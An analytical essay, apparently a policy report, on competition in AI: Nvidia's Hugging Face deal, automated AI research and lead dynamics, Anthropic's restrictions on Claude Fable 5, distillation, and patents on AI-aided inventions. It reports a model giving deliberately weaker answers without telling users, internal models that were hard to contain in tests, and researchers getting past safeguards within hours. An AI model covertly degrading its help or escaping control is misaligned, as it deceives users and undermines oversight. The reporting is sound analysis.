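Merger control lets a government act before a company acquires something its competitors need. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The price was about $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain employees. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and more than 18 million developers use it, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.

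The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). By late October, the department had not publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review, or tried to block the deal.

The questions overlap with an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. Such an offer would resemble the conditions that Mehta banned at Google. Officials have also examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD,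 whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open-source and keep working with other chip makers and cloud companies. It presents the purchase as support for an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. Nvidia has a reason to keep most of this promise. Free models and AI chips are complements, so the more people use free models, the more chips Nvidia can sell.

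But Nvidia gains only if those people run the models on its own chips. It could keep every model free and still ensure that new ones work first, or best, on Nvidia hardware. After Nvidia bought SchedMD, AI specialists worried about access to the company's software, and Nvidia made a similar promise. A voluntary promise also leaves competitors with no obvious way to complain if their chips get worse support. An enforceable promise would need measurable terms, such as giving other chip makers technical information at the same time as Nvidia's own engineers. It would also need a body to check compliance, like the Technical Committee that monitored Microsoft.

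### Deals too small to review

France's competition authority has also been investigating Nvidia, and said in July 2026 that the long investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The case concerns Nvidia's business practices, not the purchase of Hugging Face.

The European Commission's power to review a merger depends mainly on turnover. Under the main test, the companies must have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them must each sell more than €250 million in the European Union. A platform that gives away most of its services, or a research laboratory with a promising method and hardly any customers, can be worth billions and still sell too little to meet this test. In the United States, review depends first on the value of the deal, and Germany and Austria have added similar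 tests, so an expensive purchase of a company with few sales is less likely to escape review in those countries.

When Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai in 2024, Run:ai's turnover was too low for an automatic European review. Italy used a national law that lets it examine some smaller deals, then referred the case to the Commission, which approved the purchase without conditions that December. Nvidia still challenged the referral in the EU's General Court. A few months earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal under its own law. The pending Run:ai judgment should show whether a power like Italy's is enough. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine purchases of small AI companies.

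### Years in court

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Lawsuit, May 1998 | Court approves settlement, November 2002 | 4 years 6 months |
| Google search | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Remedies due to start, February 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Google advertising technology | Lawsuit, January 2023 | Remedies ruling published, September 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Announcement, September 2026 | Planned completion, first half of 2027 | Less than 10 months |

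Even these times understate the delays in the lawsuits, because a remedy often needs more work after it formally begins. Microsoft was still correcting its protocol documentation years after the settlement, and Mehta allowed six months just to write a standard licence for Google's data. Appeals can take even longer. Google's appeals against the European Commission's 2018 decision on Android lasted more than seven years before the EU's top court rejected them, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. But European orders normally apply during an appeal, so competitors do not always have to wait for the final ruling.

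When the Justice Department sued Google in 2020, ChatGPT did not exist and OpenAI's newest large language model was GPT-3. By the final judgment, OpenAI had released GPT-5. A remedy limited to the products in the original complaint would have missed the main new competitors to search engines. Mehta could include AI assistants in the remedy only because they did much the same job as a search engine. If a company used a lead in automated research to enter an unrelated industry, a court might have no such similarity to rely on.

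Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour before they end. Bell licensed the transistor cheaply while it was waiting for trial, and Mehta found that his 2024 ruling was influencing Google's contracts with partners before he ordered any remedy. Such early changes are probably the quickest benefit of a monopoly case in AI, but they depend on the company believing it might lose.

Merger review is faster because the companies usually have to wait for a decision before they combine, but officials have to predict what the buyer will do. With Hugging Face, they have to judge how Nvidia would treat other chip makers several years from now, when the models and the chips will both be different. If they approve the deal and are wrong, they will have to correct the mistake through a monopoly case of the usual length against a company that has already combined the two businesses.

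## AI laboratories that automate their own research and limit rivals' use of the result

The leading AI developers sell roughly the same systems they use for their own research. A rival or a university can therefore rent much of a leader's research capacity, which Xerox's competitors could not do, but only while the leader allows it. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leaders, stopped allowing it for part of the work of building new AI models.

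### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models wrote or helped to write a similar share of its code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

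AI does best when someone else has set a measurable goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 it made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

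Anthropic also tested models' judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a wrong choice and asking various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models can often avoid a mistake a researcher made, but the test does not show that they have better judgement overall.

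*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with human researchers more directly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The comparison covered few tasks, and the model did not choose them, but choosing experiments had been expected to be one of the last research skills at which people outperformed AI.

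This automation has not yet produced a comparable speed-up in AI progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

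Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI now helps with every model but the models improve no faster than before. The October report is better evidence of the pace of improvement because it rests on measurements.

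Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from September, similarly report that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reached conclusions consistent with both. These findings do not rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 50 percent.

One reason is that speeding up one part of a process shifts the bottleneck to another. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and every experiment still needs chips to run on.

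### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose two developers each make one month of progress per month, and one of them is six months ahead. The leader then builds a model that doubles its pace, and keeps it to itself. The follower uses the best model on sale, which raises its pace by half. In a year, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 18, so the lead grows from six months to twelve. If the leader had sold its best model, both would have made 24 and the lead would still be six. (A twelve-month lead is also shorter than it sounds, since the follower can now cover that distance in eight months.)

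The follower can also copy the leader by reading published papers, hiring the leader's staff and studying its products. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, loses another six months each year by working more slowly, and makes up half of the existing lead each year by copying. The lead grows only to nine months in the first year and to 10.5 in the second. It can never pass twelve months, because at that point the follower would gain six months a year by copying, as much as it loses by working more slowly. A lead that started above twelve months would shrink.

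Diminishing returns also help the follower. The leader has already made the easier discoveries and must look for harder ones. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, and diminishing returns cut the progress it makes over a given period from 24 months' worth to 20. If the follower makes 18 months' worth of progress itself over the same period and copies another three, the lead falls to five months.

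Limited computing power has a larger effect. AI speeds up thinking and coding, but not the chips that run the experiments. Suppose experiments used to take half of the time, and thinking and coding the other half. A month's worth of progress now takes the leader 0.75 months (half a month for experiments and a quarter for thinking and coding) and the follower about 0.83 months. In a year, the leader makes 16 months of progress and the follower 14.4, so the lead grows by 1.6 months instead of six, and with copying it shrinks.

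| Assumptions | Leader's progress in a year | Follower's progress, with any copying | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds its best model | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Follower also copies half of the initial lead | 24 | 21 | 9 |
| Copying, and harder discoveries for the leader | 20 | 21 | 5 |
| Half of the work depends on chips, no copying | 16 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Half of the work depends on chips, with copying | 16 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
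| The same, but the leader has twice as many chips | 24 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

In the last row, the leader's experiments take half as long because it has twice as many chips. The extra chips gain the leader eight months of progress a year, while withholding the model sets the follower back only 1.6 months. If experiments are the main bottleneck, a rule about who may use the best model matters much less than who can buy chips.

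In the examples so far, the leader's and follower's paces have stayed fixed. The worry about automated R&D is that the difference between them will grow, because each model helps to build the next. In the case with copying but no shortage of chips, the lead is nine months after a year. Suppose the leader's next model then triples its original pace, while the next public model only doubles the follower's. In the second year the leader makes 36 months of progress and the follower makes 24, and the lead grows to 16.5 months despite the copying. Copying can limit a lead only if the difference in pace stops growing.

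No developer has published evidence of such a widening gap. The example also assumes a generous initial speedup for the leader, since Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its own pace.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. On 9 June the company released a more capable successor in two forms. A few vetted partners received Mythos 5, while everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional classifiers (separate AI systems that check each request). If a classifier detected a potentially dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

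On page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models, which it called "frontier LLM development". Its examples were the systems that prepare training data, the infrastructure for training a model on many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model itself without notifying the user, so that Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

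Anthropic's main reason was safety. It worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks" without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. It added that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that enforcing this rule through the model itself "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

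Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. He accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. In his view, it had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) quotes Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

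Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic gave in and agreed to make the safeguards visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that it would now openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Hiding them meant it could release the model sooner and block fewer harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

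The restriction itself remained. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company improved the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred no restriction on AI research.

### Safety or advantage

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model to advance the frontier while everyone else could not, so the technology would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model promise not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else do so. He wrote that, by definition, this would stop the frontier from advancing.

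It would not follow by definition. The leader could continue with its second-best model, and a follower with access to the best one could overtake it. Howard's rule would probably reduce concentration, but it would speed up the developers whose safeguards Anthropic distrusts. Outsiders also could not easily check whether the laboratory was obeying the rule.

Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that a company sincerely concerned about safety would often act the same way as one trying to entrench itself. It suggests discussing who should decide about access instead of guessing at Anthropic's motives. That is sensible, but Anthropic's access programmes offer some evidence about those motives. They give vetted organisations fuller access to its models for cybersecurity and biology, while its help pages describe no such programme for building AI models. If Anthropic's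 only concern were weak safeguards at other laboratories, it could offer one to developers who prove that their safeguards are good. The absence of such a programme suggests that the commercial motive matters too, though it does not prove that the safety argument is a pretext, because checking a competitor's safeguards would be difficult.

The restriction probably hurts OpenAI and Google least, because they have comparable models of their own. Start-ups, universities and developers of open models depend more on what the leaders sell. In the chip industry, too, the companies that suffered most from other firms' patents were those with nothing to trade. These outsiders can still use Fable 5 for most AI research, and on the restricted tasks they get Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5's release.

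### Whether the rule still stands

The rule still stood in late November 2026, and Anthropic had extended it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it applied to a "narrow set" of tasks on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds Opus 5.5, which passes restricted requests to Opus 5. It is less clear whether the rule covers the newest model, Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, because Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, does not mention it.

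The guide lists a refusal category for requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. It gives only this commercial reason, whereas the system card had listed safety first. Developers now also pay for many of these refusals. Anthropic says it charges to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where it finds few false alarms.

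Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 across the board, yet its use for frontier AI development is not restricted. Outsiders therefore receive improved models for this work, but later than Anthropic's own researchers. If this continues, the rule will act more like a delay than a permanent ban. The delay matters more if models improve faster, since a few months could then cover several generations of models.

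### Terms of use and distillation

Anthropic controls its models mainly through access, as Celera did with its gene data. A competitor can build an equivalent model without using Claude, but customers who accept the terms of service agree not to use Claude to develop a competing model. OpenAI has a similar restriction, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

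The main dispute over these terms concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In April the White House called such campaigns industrial-scale theft. In September three American security agencies made the same accusation against six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

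Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Critics point out that Anthropic trained Claude on copyrighted text before it objected to others copying from Claude.

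Distillation somewhat resembles reverse engineering a product, which is generally legal. But a developer can attach conditions to every use of its model, and someone who opens accounts under false names breaks those conditions. Enforcing a contract against an anonymous customer in another country is difficult, so Anthropic also relies on classifiers.

Lambert believes Anthropic blocks requests to reproduce a model's written reasoning because it is especially useful for training other models. He doubts that any developer can stop this completely without making its own model less intelligent. Claude has never been officially on sale in China, but resellers there offer access for as little as a tenth of the list price. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, thought Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work. But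 Transformer reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past some of Fable 5's safeguards in a few hours. Well-funded developers may be able to do the same, while a university that follows the terms gets the weaker model.

The follower in the example copies partly through distillation. If blocking distillation cut the share of the lead that the follower copies each year from half to a quarter, the maximum lead would double from 12 months to 24, assuming both developers' paces stayed fixed. A successful block could therefore matter more in the long run than giving rivals weaker help with training infrastructure. But developers also copy through published research and hiring, which classifiers do not stop.

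### Models that only the laboratory uses

Competitors cannot distil a model that is kept internal. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

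Withholding a model for good safety reasons can still harm competition. If the laboratory keeps using the model for research, its lead may grow until the safety problem is solved. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous model from customers could, in principle, also stop its own researchers from using it to build the next one. That would remove the competitive advantage and some of the danger, but the laboratory would give up much of the model's value.

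Developers already delay releasing their models. Lambert estimates that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at least two months after it finished training the model. Even a developer that eventually releases every model can use its best one before competitors can, and this head start becomes more valuable as the model does more of the research. OpenAI's leaders hope to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer. If they succeed, they will have to decide whether to sell it to competitors.

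A company that withholds a model also forgoes subscription revenue, and chips and training runs are expensive. When several competitors are close, it may lose customers to one that releases its best work. This pressure weakens as a company's lead grows, so withholding a model would cost the leader least in the situation where it would do the most harm to competition.

### Scale and close rivals

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why the market for AI models may become more concentrated. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a company with more customers can spread the cost of training further. The same model can do many kinds of work, which favours developers of general models over specialists. Korinek and Vipra also worry that companies controlling chips, cloud computing or popular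 software will use that control to favour their own models. Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face raises a similar concern. But the paper also describes fierce competition among the leading developers.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, examines who benefits if AI suppliers gain market power, without predicting how concentrated the industry will be. A company that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but a powerful supplier can take much of the saving through the price it charges. Workers may then lose their jobs without prices falling much for customers.

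By Akimitsu's estimates, the market for models is much less concentrated than the supply of advanced chipmaking machines. If chips limit research as much as they do in the example, the suppliers of computing power and the developers that can afford the most of it may pose the greater danger.

The leading AI developers are still very close. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was roughly four months. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that a newer OpenAI model had roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had briefly led another index in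 late October. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not reveal a larger gap between the laboratories' internal models.

Falling prices also suggest that Anthropic's lead is not entrenched. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent it and $50 per million that it wrote. Five months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable 5.2, a better model, would cost $8 and $40. In June, OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic. An entrenched leader would have less reason to cut prices, though Anthropic's costs may have fallen by even more than its prices.

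Open-weight models also limit the leaders. Their developers publish the trained model, so anybody with enough chips can run and modify it, and no classifier on a leader's servers can block a request. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Some American companies already use DeepSeek's models because they are cheap. An outsider who finds Anthropic's restrictions too tight can therefore use a model that is only somewhat worse. But if much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind once the leaders block it or stop releasing their best work.

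Anthropic's rule would limit its rivals more if every leading developer adopted the same rule. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI. A researcher whose request Claude refuses can still buy help from OpenAI or Google if their terms and safeguards permit the work.

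## Who owns and profits from what AI invents

A developer that rents out its AI system might also want a share of what its customers discover with it. Patent law does not give the developer a share, because only people can be inventors. Any patent goes to the researcher who used the system or, more often, to her employer.

### Why an AI cannot be an inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for American patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The patent office refused the applications. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual" and the judges read that word to mean a human being. They left open whether inventions that people make with an AI's help can be patented. Courts in most major jurisdictions have also ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor, or at least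 not the only one, according to Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025).

To decide whether someone is an inventor, American courts ask whether she conceived the invention, which means having an idea of it so complete that a person with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A goal or a research plan is not enough. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they supply ideas.

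The guidance replaced rules from February 2024 that had borrowed a test for joint inventors, which asks, among other things, whether each person made a significant contribution. The office now applies that test only when several people worked on an invention, so a researcher working alone with an AI must have conceived the whole invention herself. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, see this as only a change of emphasis, though it sounds stricter because a complete idea is harder to show than a significant contribution. Both sets of rules rest on the same court decisions, and the office's new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) still treated the guidance as current in March 2026.

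Examiners reject any application that names an AI as an inventor. Otherwise they generally presume the people named are the real inventors. A company could therefore patent an AI's invention under an employee's name, but it could lose the patent if a competitor later showed in court that no human had conceived the invention.

### A molecule proposed by a model

If a chemist at a drug company asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model generates 200, she has not invented anything yet because she has only stated a goal. If she then works out how to change one so that the body absorbs it better, she has conceived the changed molecule and can be its inventor. A colleague who devises a new way to manufacture it can be the inventor of that process. Their employer would normally own both patents, provided the molecule and the process are new and not obvious.

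It is less clear who, if anyone, could patent a molecule that works exactly as the model proposed it. After reading the model's answer, the chemist has a complete molecule in mind, and the patent office cites old decisions that allow inventors to take ideas from books and other people. But she did not form the idea herself. The guidance does not resolve this, so a careful company would have its chemists improve the molecule and record what they contributed.

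The developer of the model gets no patent in either case. Its engineers could be joint inventors only if they had contributed significantly to this particular molecule. But if the developer ran its own drug programme, its chemists could be the inventors. The rule against AI inventors therefore does little to limit a company with a powerful research system, which needs only enough scientists to understand and improve what the system proposes.

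### What the patent figures measure

In the model of pre-emptive patenting, a dominant company with cheap research can block many routes into its market. Patent counts give mixed evidence of whether this has begun. Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83 percent in three years, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). But American grants of AI patents that year were about 7 percent lower than in 2023, and total American patent applications fell by 9 percent. A large increase in machine-made inventions should have raised total applications, though a few companies could still be building patent thickets while others file less.

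These counts also measure patents on AI technology rather than inventions made by AI. A drug that an AI discovered would not normally count, but a chatbot that people designed without AI would. Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, points out that AI can write a patent application, make the invention or be its subject, and that one application may involve all three. The published statistics cover only applications in which AI is the subject of the invention.

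WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 18,862 patent families on generative AI published in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. A patent family groups the filings for one invention. About three-quarters of these families came from inventors in China, and only about 9 percent of the 2025 families appeared in more than one jurisdiction. A patent applies only in the jurisdiction that granted it, so most of these filings could not stop a manufacturer in Europe or the United States from using the inventions.

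Patent applications typically become public 18 months after filing. The 2025 figures therefore mostly reflect work from 2023 and early 2024, when AI systems could do far less research than they can now. If a company had filed a thicket of overlapping, AI-generated applications in June 2026, outsiders would not see most of them until the end of 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers with the best research systems, file few patent applications. IFI CLAIMS counted 27 American applications from OpenAI in 2025 and seven from Anthropic, compared with 671 AI applications from Google and 585 from Microsoft. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't seem to be using patents to keep rivals out. They might be vulnerable if AI companies began to sue each other over patents, as chip makers did, because they would have few patents to offer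 in a cross-licence.

### SoftBank's sudden lead

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, owns more generative AI patent families than any other company. All but seven of its 2,985 families were published in 2024 and 2025. WIPO reports that SoftBank filed nearly all of them in 2023, which is about eight a day.

This is the kind of mass filing that people expect from AI, but there is little evidence that AI produced it. Patentology mentions a report that AI is "likely to be a factor" in SoftBank's patenting. WIPO attributes the growth to the company's investment in AI and does not discuss how its staff made the inventions or wrote the applications. The number of applications doesn't prove that AI was used, since SoftBank could have paid people to do the work. Preparing an application typically costs many thousands of dollars. At $10,000 each, 2,985 applications would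 cost about $30 million, which is not much for one of OpenAI's largest investors. If AI did help in 2023, it probably helped more with writing the applications than with making the inventions.

WIPO's count also includes applications that no patent office has approved. SoftBank's filings will pose little threat to competitors until examiners decide how many deserve a patent and how broad each should be.

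### Cheap applications

Better signs of AI-written applications come from Australia, where inventors can pay A$100 to file a provisional application, a preliminary description that secures an early date for a full application. From January to October 2025, people and companies without a patent attorney filed 2,563 of these, up from an average of 934 in the same months of the previous five years. For the first time in at least 30 years, they filed more than attorneys did.

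Mark Summerfield, who writes Patentology, can think of no plausible cause except cheap generative AI. He has not examined the applications, which are not yet public, but the applicants fit his explanation. They included 1,121 individuals and 349 companies that had filed nothing since 2010. One person filed 48 applications, and the most active individuals tended to file on unrelated subjects.

Few of these applications will keep anyone out of a market. In 2017 Summerfield found that more than 90 percent of self-filed provisional applications led to nothing further. Full applications in Australia, most of which come from abroad through attorneys, fell from 24,777 in the first ten months of 2024 to 22,420 in the same months of 2025. The more likely harm is delay, if examiners have to spend time on weak applications that their owners cannot explain.

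A large company could use provisional applications more effectively. Under the American fees of April 2024, a provisional application of up to 100 pages cost such a company $300, so 1,000 machine-written ones would have cost $300,000. The company could then wait up to a year to see which ideas became valuable and file full applications only for those, while keeping the earlier filing date.

Villasenor argues that a provisional patent application should not secure a priority date for an invention that no human had conceived when the company filed it. He would also limit how many provisional applications a full application can rely on, and reconsider a fee schedule that makes it cheaper to split a long provisional application into shorter ones. One 200-page application cost a large company $1,140, while two 100-page applications cost $600 in total. A limit would be easier to enforce than the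 conception rule, because an examiner can count applications but cannot easily find out what an employee had in mind a year earlier.

### Publishing ideas to keep them free

AI can also prevent patents. An invention must be new to be patented, so a public description can stop anyone who applies later from patenting it or an obvious variation of it. Alexander Reben created the website All Prior Art, in 2016 or earlier, to exploit this rule by recombining text from existing patents and publishing the results. He admits that most of them will be nonsense, but publishing millions costs almost nothing.

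Someone might publish machine-written descriptions of inventions to weaken the patent system, but a company could also do it to reserve a field for itself. American law gives an inventor one year after publishing an invention to apply for a patent on it. A company could publish a huge database of descriptions, which would immediately block competitors from patenting those inventions, and then spend the year searching the database for ideas worth patenting. This could work even if only a few of the descriptions turned out to be useful.

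This works only if the descriptions legally count as a "printed publication". In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), the Federal Circuit considered whether a student's report on a university web page qualified. It asked whether an interested, skilled person making a reasonable effort would have found the report, either through a search engine or because it appeared in a prominent forum for the subject.

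Villasenor thinks a giant machine-written database fails both tests, because it is neither meaningfully indexed nor a prominent forum. A description is not meaningfully indexed if finding it takes a search so specific that a skilled person would not know to try it. A forum becomes prominent because specialists expect to find good work there, and they would have no reason to read millions of pages of nonsense. His more basic objection is that the law judges an invention against what a skilled person would know, and a text that no human has understood has not added to human knowledge.

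He acknowledges that a publisher could answer these points. The judges in *Blue Calypso* noted no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the report, which suggests that one successful search might be enough. The publisher could even post a list of searches that lead to each description. And the skilled person is a legal fiction, presumed to know all the relevant literature even if a real engineer would be unlikely to read it.

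The argument from nonsense is strongest against websites like Reben's, but it will weaken as AI systems write fewer, more accurate descriptions and AI search makes them easier to find. Villasenor's point about human understanding would still apply. It fits the rule on inventors because, under both, something that only a machine has generated stays outside the patent system until a person understands it. But his proposal would deprive challengers of a cheap defence, which is to publish designs they fear a dominant company will patent.

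Better AI might also make more inventions obvious. If patent examiners assumed that a skilled person has the best AI search tools, fewer inventions would qualify for a patent. Villasenor opposes this assumption because, at first, only a few people may be able to afford those tools. Everyone else would have to meet a standard based on tools they do not have.

### A share of customers' discoveries

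A developer that cannot be the inventor can still ask for a share of the income by contract. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in January that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and payment by results would "share in the value created". *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* reports that on OpenAI's podcast she gave the example of a successful drug, on which OpenAI would receive "a licensed portion of all its sales". Efrati's headline, *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*, made this sound like a settled policy.

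Kevin Weil of OpenAI then clarified that the company was not doing this and that Friar had meant possible partnerships with large organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that OpenAI would negotiate any such agreement separately with a company and that individual users would not be affected. In February the chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

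OpenAI's known moves since then have been different. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that by August some large customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's AI completed a task, such as handling a customer's complaint. This arrangement gives OpenAI no share of a discovery. In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies manage the development of new medicines.

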